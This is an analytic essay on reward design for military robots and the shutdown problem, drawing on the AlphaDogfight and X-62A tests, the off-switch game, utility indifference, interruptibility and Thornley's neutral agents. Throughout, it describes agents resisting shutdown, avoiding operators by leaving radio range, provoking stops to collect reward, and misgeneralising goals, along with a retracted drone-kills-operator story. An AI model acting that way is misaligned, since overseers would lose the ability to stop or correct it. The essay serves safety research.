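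Javorsek said the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that the organisers hadn't considered, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He didn't name collision as the artefact, but a missing collision rule would fit his description.

Flying at the enemy can still make sense in real combat, where the training limits don't apply, and Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot for him. Whether it makes sense depends on how much the aircraft is worth. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its head-on passes, a kill earns 100 points, and a collision destroys both aircraft. If losing its own aircraft deducts 100 points, the pass averages 60 points without a collision and 0 with one, so attacking is never worse on average than breaking off. If the loss deducts 300 points, the pass averages only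 20 points without a collision and −200 with one, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of collision is below about 9%. A designer can weigh this trade-off only if the simulator includes collisions.

### Caution and aggression against different opponents

Lockheed's agent contained three policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get behind the opponent. The other two, which Lockheed called the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, attacked from any direction.

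The conservative policy gave hits the same value at any distance, so it took long shots that did little damage and worked as hard to escape distant fire as close fire. The aggressive policy gave close hits, scored or taken, up to twice the value of distant ones. It moved in for the shots that did the most damage, did less to avoid distant fire, and left itself open to counterattack. The names are slightly misleading, because the policies differ mainly in how they weight hits by distance, and neither values its own survival much more than the other does relative to a kill.

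Pope and colleagues flew each policy against 13 versions of their combined agent, with 100 fights against each. The conservative policy averaged 28 wins against the most aggressive versions and 22 against the most defensive ones. The aggressive policy did better against the defensive versions, averaging 22 wins to 19. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the groups contain only two and three versions, with one version in both.

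Adding up all the fights gives a firmer comparison:

| Policy | Fights | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative shooter | 1,300 | 401 | 691 | 208 |
| Aggressive shooter | 1,300 | 355 | 762 | 183 |

The conservative policy won more and lost less against these opponents, but they were all Lockheed's own agents, and many of them contained one or both of the policies they were fighting. In tests against scripted opponents and earlier versions of Lockheed's agent, the aggressive policy did better from a favourable start, and the policy that tried to get behind its opponent did better from an even one. In the final, Lockheed's combined agent lost to an opponent more aggressive than any of these policies.

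No policy was best everywhere because the value of avoiding a shot depends on who is shooting and from where. The selector could respond to these differences, and against every opponent it did at least as well as the best single policy, often much better. A designer who has to fix in advance how a robot treats danger should expect that choice to be wrong for some opponents, even if it was the best on average in testing.

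### The danger that did have a price

The minimum altitude was a different kind of problem because it carried a penalty from the beginning. An agent that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight at once. Yet Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials Heron's agents had hit the limit almost 50% of the time in defensive situations. An agent with an opponent behind it has a strong reason to dive, and it may not have had enough practice near the ground to learn where to stop.

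Heron's main aim for the last trial was zero altitude losses, though Bell didn't explain how the team pursued it. Banger tested this in the fifth fight by taking the agent down to the altitude limit, and it stayed above. One match is a small test, but Banger wanted to win and was targeting the agent's known weakness.

Lockheed's methods are public. Its penalty for low flying began at around 1,300 feet, about 300 feet above the limit. The team also biased a quarter of the training fights for its individual policies towards low altitude. If an opponent kept driving the agent into the limit, the team took this as a sign that it needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

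The selector also had its own altitude penalty. Each policy had already learned to stay high enough by itself, but Pope and colleagues feared that switching between them could produce a descent that none of them would have flown alone. One version of the selector without the penalty lost 3 of its 300 test fights by flying too low, no more than several versions that had it. The policies still had their own penalties, so the extra one may have been unnecessary. But the worry was reasonable, because behaviours that are safe separately don't necessarily stay safe when software alternates between them.

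### The same problem with pilots aboard

DARPA next put agents in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A collision could now do real damage, whether or not anyone had specified a penalty for it. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), agents made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and ended by dogfighting a crewed F-16.

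Before these flights, the engineers added rules that the simulated agents had lacked, including limits to keep the aircraft from breaking up. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a team that encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised its flight software within a day. The team also increased the danger gradually, having the X-62A fly defensively first, then attack, then make nose-to-nose passes. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the minimum for human pilots in training and 20 times that of the closest passes reported from the simulated contest.

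The two pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. DARPA said the AI never broke the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a later test in May 2024, in which an AI-controlled F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

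This is good evidence that engineers can keep a trained agent within safety limits in a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because the public accounts don't make clear whether they had learned to keep their distance or whether separate software blocked their dangerous manoeuvres. The difference matters to a reviewer because an agent that depends on that software becomes dangerous again if the software fails or someone removes it. DARPA and the Air Force also kept the dogfight results secret, so outsiders can't tell how much flying safely reduced the agents' chances of winning.

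### Flight tests since then

Later tests have covered more of what the 2020 contest left out. In one X-62A project, an agent flew missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. This tests self-protection directly, but evading a missile is easier than deciding when to abandon a mission to evade one.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes another project, in which the agent used an infrared sensor instead of perfect information to find a crewed T-38 jet. It carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. Sensor accuracy also affects the risk of collision. An agent that knows its opponent's exact position can deliberately miss it by 100 feet, but if its estimate may be off by 150 feet, the same manoeuvre could cause a collision.

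In April 2026, the Test Pilot School also tested stronger safety rules on the X-62A, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The release doesn't include how often the rules intervened, which would be one of the more useful numbers to publish.

The work has since moved to VENOM, a programme that fits standard F-16s with an autonomy kit. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that these aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that an agent controlled one in the air in July. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to move on to fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, and the results are meant to help develop uncrewed jets.

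Some of these safety limits could reasonably be relaxed for an uncrewed jet, because a collision can't kill anyone on board and its owner may want it to turn harder or pass closer than a crewed one. But there may be a pilot in the other aircraft or a town underneath, and a designer who deletes a rule because it protected the crew could also remove the only protection those people had.

### Finding the missing costs

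A reviewer would do better to start with a list of the ways such robots are actually lost than to ask why the survival weight is 1,000 and not 500 or 2,000. For the supply vehicle, the list might include drones, mines, mud, flat batteries and capture. For each one, the designer should show that the simulated vehicle can be lost that way, that the loss lowers its score, and that it happened often enough in training for the vehicle to learn from it. Collision in the AlphaDogfight Trials appears to have failed the first condition. The minimum altitude met the first two, but Heron's early agents still hit it almost half the time when they were on the defensive.

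With little extra work, the designer can also test for dangers that the list has missed by multiplying the survival weight by ten, training the robot again, and comparing where it goes. The robot should usually keep further away than before from a danger that the simulator includes. If it drives through the same field at the same speed, it may already have been as careful as it could be, or the simulator may have nothing in that field that can damage it.

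## Keeping the operator able to stop the robot

Multiplying the survival weight by ten also changes what a robot gains or loses by obeying its operator. Suppose the supply vehicle is halfway to the soldiers and can take only the direct route, which has an 80% chance of delivery and a 20% chance of destruction. The operator sees families walking out of a village onto the road ahead and sends a stop command. The vehicle hasn't detected them, and its objective covers only the delivery and its own survival.

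If a delivery is worth 100 points and survival has a weight of L, continuing scores 80 − 0.2L. Stopping delivers nothing and scores 0, but if the designer carelessly defines loss as any time the vehicle ceases to operate, stopping scores −L.

| Survival weight L | Going on | Stopping, if a stop isn't a loss | Stopping, if a stop is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | −100 |
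| 400 | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| 1,000 | −120 | 0 | −1,000 |

In the top row, survival has no value, and continuing still scores 80 points more than stopping, so the mission reward alone favours ignoring the order. When L is 100, continuing scores 60 points more than stopping if a stop doesn't count as a loss, and 160 more if it does. Under the careless definition, which counts a stop as a loss, each point added to L widens the gap by 0.8 points. A designer who raises L to make the vehicle more careful therefore also makes it less obedient.

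When L, the penalty for losing the vehicle, is above 400, a vehicle that doesn't count a stop as a loss scores more by stopping than by continuing. The order to stop doesn't affect this score, so stopping doesn't show obedience. Turning back also scores 0, so the vehicle would have given up before the order arrived. On a quieter road, where families are more likely to be walking, a vehicle with a 98% chance of delivery and a 2% chance of loss would score more by stopping only if L were above 4,900.

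Even with a carefully defined goal, the vehicle can score higher by continuing than by stopping. If halting leaves it in the open under drones, with a 40% chance of destruction, then stopping carries an expected penalty of 0.4L, where L is the penalty for destruction, and continuing scores higher whatever the value of L. An operator therefore needs to be able to order the vehicle to return or move to cover, as well as to halt.

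A robot's survival goal doesn't matter if the stop command simply cuts the motor. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that it is easy to build a simple agent that shuts down when someone presses a button. They study the problems that arise when an agent can consider disabling the button or deceiving the people who would press it.

A much simpler robot can still learn to avoid its operator. Suppose operators stop one trip in four on the main road, for reasons unrelated to the danger to the vehicle. With L at 100, the average score there falls from 60 to 45. In a valley out of radio range, the motor cut-off still works but cannot receive the stop signal. A trip through the valley has a 75% chance of delivery and a 25% chance of loss, which scores 50 on average. A vehicle trained by trial and error on those scores will take the valley, even though it is more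 dangerous and the vehicle's software has no representation of an operator.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about a military robot turning on its operator describes an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, according to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. In his story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human gave the final instruction and sometimes refused to let it attack. The drone killed the operator because it "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, according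 to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces a correction that the society added to its website on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, he said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible anyway.

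So the story is not evidence of what any drone has done, or of how likely such behaviour is. It is still a reasonable thought experiment, and it makes the same point as the top row of the table. The drone attacks its operator because it gets points for destroying missile sites, even though its goal gives no value to survival.

Killing the operator also raises the drone's score only if silence counts as permission to fire, a detail that most retellings leave out. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator refuses three of them, so the drone scores 70. Killing the operator raises the score to 100 if the drone may fire unless someone objects, but lowers it to 0 if the drone needs approval first, since nobody is left to give it. To learn the attack by trial and error, a drone would also need a simulator in which it could hit the operator, and would have to do so at least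 once by chance. A drone that plans ahead could work out the attack from a good enough model of the world, but that takes more capability.

The tower illustrates an objection that Soares and colleagues had made eight years earlier to adding penalties for deception, blocking the stop button and so on. They argued that the agent would still gain by getting round its operators, so it would search for a method the penalties didn't cover. They advised removing that incentive instead, and compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

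### The off-switch game

The vehicle in the table gains nothing from the stop command because the command doesn't change any of its estimates. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines a robot that is built to maximise the value of the outcome to a human, but is unsure how much its action is worth to them and treats a stop as evidence about that worth. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

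Suppose the action is worth 60 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1, and the human knows which. The robot's options score:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 200 = 34
- waiting for the human: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54
- switching itself off: 0

Waiting is worth 20 points more than acting because the human prevents the harm in the one case in ten where acting would cause it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

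A survival value can undo this result. If the robot also deducts P points for being switched off, waiting scores 54 − 0.1P, which falls below 34 once P passes 200. This limit doesn't depend on the probability of harm, because the robot stops deferring whenever its penalty for being switched off exceeds the harm that the human would prevent. An operator may want to stop a carrier merely to spare a farmer's crop, a harm of perhaps 5 points. Any P above 5 would then be too high, so the safe penalty for an authorised stop is zero.

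If stopping the robot really would be 250 points worse for the army, because the enemy would capture the vehicle, a well-informed operator would take that into account and let it continue. The damage comes when the robot's goal includes a penalty for stopping that the operator doesn't share.

### Where the game stops helping

The result assumes that the human knows better than the robot. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then scores 54 − 74e, which is less than the 34 for acting without waiting when e is more than about 27%. Many operators would do better than that. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 3%, and the robot would bypass an operator who is wrong one time in 25, even though its confidence might come from a bad sensor.

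Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard, which should not defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and human errors, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to a human who sometimes errs.

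Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot very unsure of itself lowers its value to its user, and lowers it more when the robot has more actions to choose from. A carrier that asks for approval at every junction is close to a remote-controlled one. Asking also takes time, and in the example above, acting at once is better if the delay loses more than 20 points. With drones overhead, a minute's wait on the road might lose that many.

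The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. Soares and colleagues objected, more fundamentally, that uncertainty covers only the questions the designers left open. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. A carrier could likewise be unsure which position needs water most, and welcome an operator's advice, but have an objective under which delivering to one of them is always good.

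Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about the basic idea. He compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, either because it respects the request or because the request is a sign of danger. Thorstad is writing about systems that might cause an existential catastrophe, and he thinks the case that they would resist shutdown needs far more support than it has. His argument doesn't apply to the supply vehicle in the table as specified, because its objective has no term for respecting people and no uncertainty that a request could reduce, but it does suggest that the vehicle's designers should add one or the other.

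### Paying the robot to stop

Awarding points for obeying a stop command can give the vehicle a reason to avoid the command or to provoke it. On the direct route with L at 100, continuing scores 60 points. If obeying earns 50, the vehicle still gains by avoiding the command, while an award of 70 makes it worth provoking one, perhaps by steering towards a hospital until the operator intervenes. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both results. Only an award of exactly 60 points removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the cargo or the danger does.

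*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed an agent that is indifferent to whether it is stopped. In the paper's scenario, a person in a room has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An ordinary agent has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, while an indifferent one doesn't. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the software recalculates the points added for a stop so that a stopped agent always scores what it would expect if nobody stopped it. The vehicle then expects 60 points on the direct route whether the chance of a stop is 1% or 99%, and it won't give up even a fraction of a point to change that chance.

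They judged the method against five conditions: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, ensure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its job. Indifference makes the agent shut down on command, but gives it no incentive to build machines that obey shutdown commands or to keep its own stop mechanism working. Suppose the antenna that receives stop commands works loose, and tightening it would delay the delivery enough to lose one point. The vehicle scores 60 if it leaves the antenna broken and 59 if it repairs it, so it will never make the repair, however dangerous it would be to lose the antenna.

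Indifference can also lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average if it only watches. It can instead build a small arm that presses its stop button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score "if nobody presses it" is 10, and the agent also receives 10 points for being stopped. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 points whichever way the coin lands. A supply vehicle with this objective might send alarming reports whenever a trip was going badly, so that the operator would stop it and it would receive the score of a better trip.

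Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the coin problem. They thought the neglect of the stop mechanism would be harder to fix, and concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions.

### Keeping stops out of what the robot learns

The vehicle that learned to take the valley needs a less ambitious remedy. *Safely interruptible agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats a stop during training as a temporary override of the robot's choice of action. Some training methods can then ignore the override when learning. Q-learning, for instance, values each action by the best thing the robot could do next, rather than by what it actually did. According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such methods learn the same best policy as they would without interruptions, provided the interruptions aren't too frequent.

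In the valley example, the main road keeps its value of 60 even though operators stop a quarter of the trips, so the vehicle has no reason to prefer the valley, which has a value of 50. This works only if the training program records the stop as an override. If it records the stop as an ordinary hazard of the main road, like mud, the road's value falls to 45 again.

Safe interruptibility keeps training from teaching a robot to avoid being stopped, but it doesn't make the robot obey. A planner that can predict a stop and is rewarded for finishing may still work out that avoiding the stop scores higher. This may not matter much for present supply vehicles, since few of them plan around their operators. The method also works with ordinary training software, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of only three proposals with experimental support.

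### A robot with shutdown as its goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, the opposite of survival. People would offer shutdown as a reward for useful work, so the supply vehicle would deliver its load in order to be switched off afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits: reinforcement learning could produce such a system, it would avoid some of the dangerous behaviour that comes from instrumental convergence, and it would act as a trip wire. A system that had become capable enough to escape its controls would presumably use that capability to shut itself down, alerting people to the danger with fairly little harm.

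The main objection to Goldstein and Robinson's proposal is that the robot might do harm to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to rewarding an agent too much for stopping. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome it. The risk is serious for an armed robot, which could quickly get its operator to stop it by shooting at the wrong building.

### A robot that is neutral about when it stops

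The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to keep the robot from caring when it is shut down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that if it has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it.

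Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have preferences between two courses of events only if both end in shutdown at the same time. Their preferences are therefore incomplete, as people's often are. In Thornley's example, someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Similarly, the agent works as hard as it can for however long it has, but no improvement is large enough to make it prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

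His worked example uses paperclips, but deliveries will do. The robot can allow a shutdown or spend one delivery's worth of effort on resisting it:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Deliveries if early | Deliveries if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary robot resists shutdown because resisting gives 1.8 expected deliveries and allowing it gives 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one delivery and resisting gives none. If it comes late, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it and ignores that resisting makes late shutdown more likely. Thornley proves that agents with this pattern never resist when resisting gives a worse result for each shutdown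 time. That condition may fail on a battlefield, where the valley out of radio range may also be the shortest way to the soldiers. Resisting by taking that route wouldn't reduce deliveries, so the proof wouldn't apply.

To train this, designers place an agent in the same situation many times, erase its memory in between, and pay it less for repeating the same run length. Cullen and colleagues used this formula:

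reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (share of the available coins collected)

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number below 1, set to 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it a third time and about 1.11 times for choosing the long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

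*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) first showed that simple agents could learn to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs before shutdown in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent collects coins. Cullen and colleagues then trained larger agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, each with a button that delays shutdown. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly even choice between run lengths, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the training method. An agent that picks one of two lengths about 79% of the time scores about 0.75. A language model answering written versions of the same choice scored 0.96.

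The agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward did. That measure omits the main drawback, which is the value lost by sometimes choosing the shorter run. Suppose a short run can reach a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4. An agent that chooses between them at random averages 3 and counts as perfectly useful, while an ordinary agent presses the delay button every time and gets 4. Thorstad objects that the loss has no upper limit. If the long run's coin were worth 400, the first agent would average 201 and the ordinary agent would get 400. Cullen and colleagues accept this loss deliberately, because an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

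A later account of the same work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on the forum LessWrong, adds a harder test in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Training lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is a large improvement in a situation the training hadn't covered. It still falls far short of the behavior Thornley proved for a neutral agent, which never makes such a sacrifice, and no army would accept a carrier that interfered with three stop commands in ten.

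*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these approaches by treating shutdown as a game in which the human's willingness to stop the robot is part of the message the robot receives. It assumes that preferences about what the robot does are independent of preferences about whether it shuts down. A commander's preferences might violate this assumption, because stopping an ammunition carrier in a wood is very different from stopping it at a hospital gate.

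### An enemy who also wants the robot to stop

All of these remedies come from models that include a robot and the people responsible for it, but no enemy. Adding an enemy changes the remedies' effects. An indifferent robot gets the same compensation for a stop command faked by an enemy as for a real one, so it has no reason to guard against fakes. A robot that seeks shutdown might let a missile hit it. Thornley's neutral robot would give up nothing to avoid an early end, so if destruction counts as an end, it wouldn't slow down to avoid mines.

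The designer might be able to fix the neutral robot by specifying that only an authorised stop ends a run, and that a wrecked robot stays in the run and delivers nothing until the time is up. For any given stopping time, the robot would then make more deliveries by avoiding mines, so it would protect itself against the enemy while staying neutral about when its operator stops it. Nothing attacks the agent in the published gridworlds, so whether this would work in training is a guess.

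An ordinary survival weight needs the same distinction. This is easy to write in a simulator, where the program records who caused each event, but in the field the robot has only its sensors and radio. A person who opens its hull may be an enemy soldier or a mechanic, and a robot trained to drive away when anyone touches it could run over the mechanic.

Fake stop commands can also undermine the reasoning in the off-switch game. In the earlier example, the action is worth 60 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. If only the operator can send a stop, a stop means that the action is harmful. But if an enemy sends convincing fakes in more than about 37% of the missions that would have gone well, so many stops are fake that ignoring a stop has a higher expected value than obeying it. A robot that reasons this way would then ignore every stop, including the real ones, and the operator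 would lose control even though the enemy hadn't blocked any messages.

Authentication is meant to protect against fake stop orders. The receiver checks that a message comes from someone who holds the right secret key and isn't a recording of an old order. If only 1% of good missions receive a fake that passes the check, a stop is genuine more than 90% of the time, and obeying is clearly better. But the check shows only that the sender has the key, which an enemy who captures a working control station may also have. A unit therefore needs a way to cancel keys and to tell its robots who is in command after a handover.

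A separate component that mission rewards cannot influence should check whether a stop command is genuine, and the planner should not override the result. If the planner is rewarded for deliveries and also does this check, training will favour rejecting stop commands, because each rejection lets the robot finish another trip.

A robot that obeys a fake halt order may be lost along with its load, while one that ignores a real order may kill civilians. For an armed robot the second mistake is usually much worse, so it makes sense to require less proof for an order to cease fire than for an order to resume firing. The enemy will exploit this with fake orders if it can. An army that wants its robots to stop reliably has to accept that some will stop when they shouldn't, and it should account for those losses in its planning rather than by making the robots give more weight to their own survival.

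### When no order arrives

Authentication can't help if jamming blocks the message altogether. The robot then follows its lost-link default, which someone chose before the mission. Each choice gives a jammer something different:

| Default after losing contact | Benefit to the robot's own side | Benefit to an enemy who jams it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The load may still arrive | The operator can no longer stop it |
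| Return | The vehicle may survive | Jamming alone cancels the delivery |
| Halt | Nothing moves without supervision | A stationary target, or a vehicle to capture |
| Wait a set time, then return | Short interruptions don't end the mission | A delay in a place the enemy has chosen |

It may be reasonable for an unarmed carrier that loses contact with its operator to continue along a road the operator has already approved. An armed robot needs separate defaults for movement and for weapons. It can keep moving towards home while its permission to fire lapses. This also removes the drone's incentive to cut the link in Hamilton's story, because doing so would end its permission to fire.

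Permission to continue can lapse in the same way. An operator might approve the next 40 minutes or the next 5 kilometres, after which the carrier returns unless someone renews the approval. One proposal that Cullen and colleagues survey puts a similar time limit on the goal itself, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period.

The default also affects how the vehicle behaves before it loses contact. With L at 100 and one trip in four stopped, the vehicle averages 45 points on the main road while the operator can reach it. If the default is to continue, it averages 60 without contact, so losing contact gains it 15 points. If the default is to return, it scores 0, so it may avoid a sheltered road merely because the signal there is weak. Making the scores with and without contact equal would remove both incentives, but then the vehicle would put no effort into keeping its radio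 working. It is probably better to use a simpler rule, in which the operator marks beforehand the stretches where the vehicle may go without contact, and the planner treats everywhere else without a signal as closed.

### A stop outside the learned system

Because every goal-based remedy has known failures, an armed robot also needs a stop that doesn't depend on its goals. This can be a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors or the weapon when it receives an authenticated order. The planner's score for continuing, including any weight on survival, has no effect on the circuit, and engineers can check the circuit without understanding what the robot has learned. Armed forces may have a legal duty to let operators deactivate a weapon, and they can show an inspector a working circuit much more easily than they can show that the robot's goals won't lead it to resist shutdown.

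Cutting the power isn't always safe. A carrier may block the only road out of a village, and an aircraft without power falls on whatever is below it. Soares and colleagues raise the same problem for an agent that is constructing a building when it is told to stop, since stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. For an aircraft, the separate system may need to take over and fly a simple fixed route to a landing place. That system then needs its own navigation and becomes a second robot whose behavior someone has to specify.

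A separate stop also gives the enemy a valuable target, since one forged order would be certain to disable the robot. A large red stop button on the hull protects the soldiers who load the robot, but anyone who catches up with it can also use the button. A unit might cover the button or disable it beyond a certain point on the road, but this would make the robot harder to stop for friendly soldiers who meet it there.

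The cut-off circuit must also be truly separate from the robot's main computer, because a fault in that computer can block any stop order that passes through it. The pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI by hand, but the operator of a carrier 15 kilometres past the last truck can stop it only by radio. Even with a separate circuit, a planner that can choose where to drive can take the vehicle into the valley where no order arrives, so the cut-off should have its own timer that halts the vehicle or sends it home when the operator has been silent for too long.

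## Whether a survival value stays safe in more capable systems

A timer on the cut-off circuit limits the damage when a planner drives the vehicle out of radio range, but it is not evidence of whether a planner that obeyed every stop command in training will obey one at the front. A designer can work out by hand where the supply vehicle in the earlier examples changes course. This is harder with a robot that has learned from millions of trials, or one that plans with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which is trained on huge amounts of text.

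More capable robots raise three separate worries. A written survival value may have a different effect in new conditions. A robot may protect itself even though nobody gave it a survival value. And a written survival value may add to any reasons the robot already has to avoid being stopped. People often cite evidence for one of these worries as if it supported the others, but an experiment in which a chatbot resists shutdown provides very little evidence about whether a survival value in a route planner is safe.

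### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles on its way from the left of each level to a coin. Only the coin earned points. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

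The reward was correct, but in every training level running right earned the same score as fetching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can also misgeneralise a badly specified goal. The vehicle that learned to take the valley route, out of radio range, was a different case because its rewards did favour that route.

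Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule without one. If the agent scores badly but a goal explains its path better, they count it as goal misgeneralisation. On a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked reliably to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so an inspector couldn't run it on a vehicle's driving record.

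A survival value can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every safe trip in the vehicle's training ended at the depot. Driving home and staying intact earned the same score, so the vehicle may have learned to drive home rather than to stay intact. If so, when enemy artillery starts to hit the depot, the vehicle will drive skilfully into the shelling. The survival weight has not changed since the designer set it, but the behaviour it produced no longer protects the vehicle.

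Obedience has the same weakness if staying operational and obeying orders never conflicted in training:

| Situation | A vehicle that obeys | A vehicle that stays operational | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones ahead, operator orders a halt under trees | Halts | Halts | Yes |
| Clear road, no order | Drives on | Drives on | Yes |
| Operator orders a halt in the open, under drones, to spare families on the road | Halts | Drives to cover | No |
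| Operator orders it to power down for good | Powers down | Keeps running | No |

In the top two rows, training would not favor either vehicle over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because they provide more frequent feedback. Staying operational provides constant feedback, while stop commands are rare, so a designer has some reason to fear that the vehicle would learn survival as its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that a system's incentive to avoid a human override comes from the goal it actually acquired, even if the intended goal was ordinary.

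Another of the team's experiments is even closer to the case of survival. In a maze of keys and chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key worked well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

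The vehicle must survive to make deliveries, roughly as the agents in these experiments needed keys to open chests, but survival earns no reward of its own. A vehicle trained under constant attack, where surviving was the hard part, might keep hiding in a quiet sector while the soldiers wait for water. Nobody has shown this in a real vehicle, and the agents were small networks playing arcade games.

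### Putting the conflict into training

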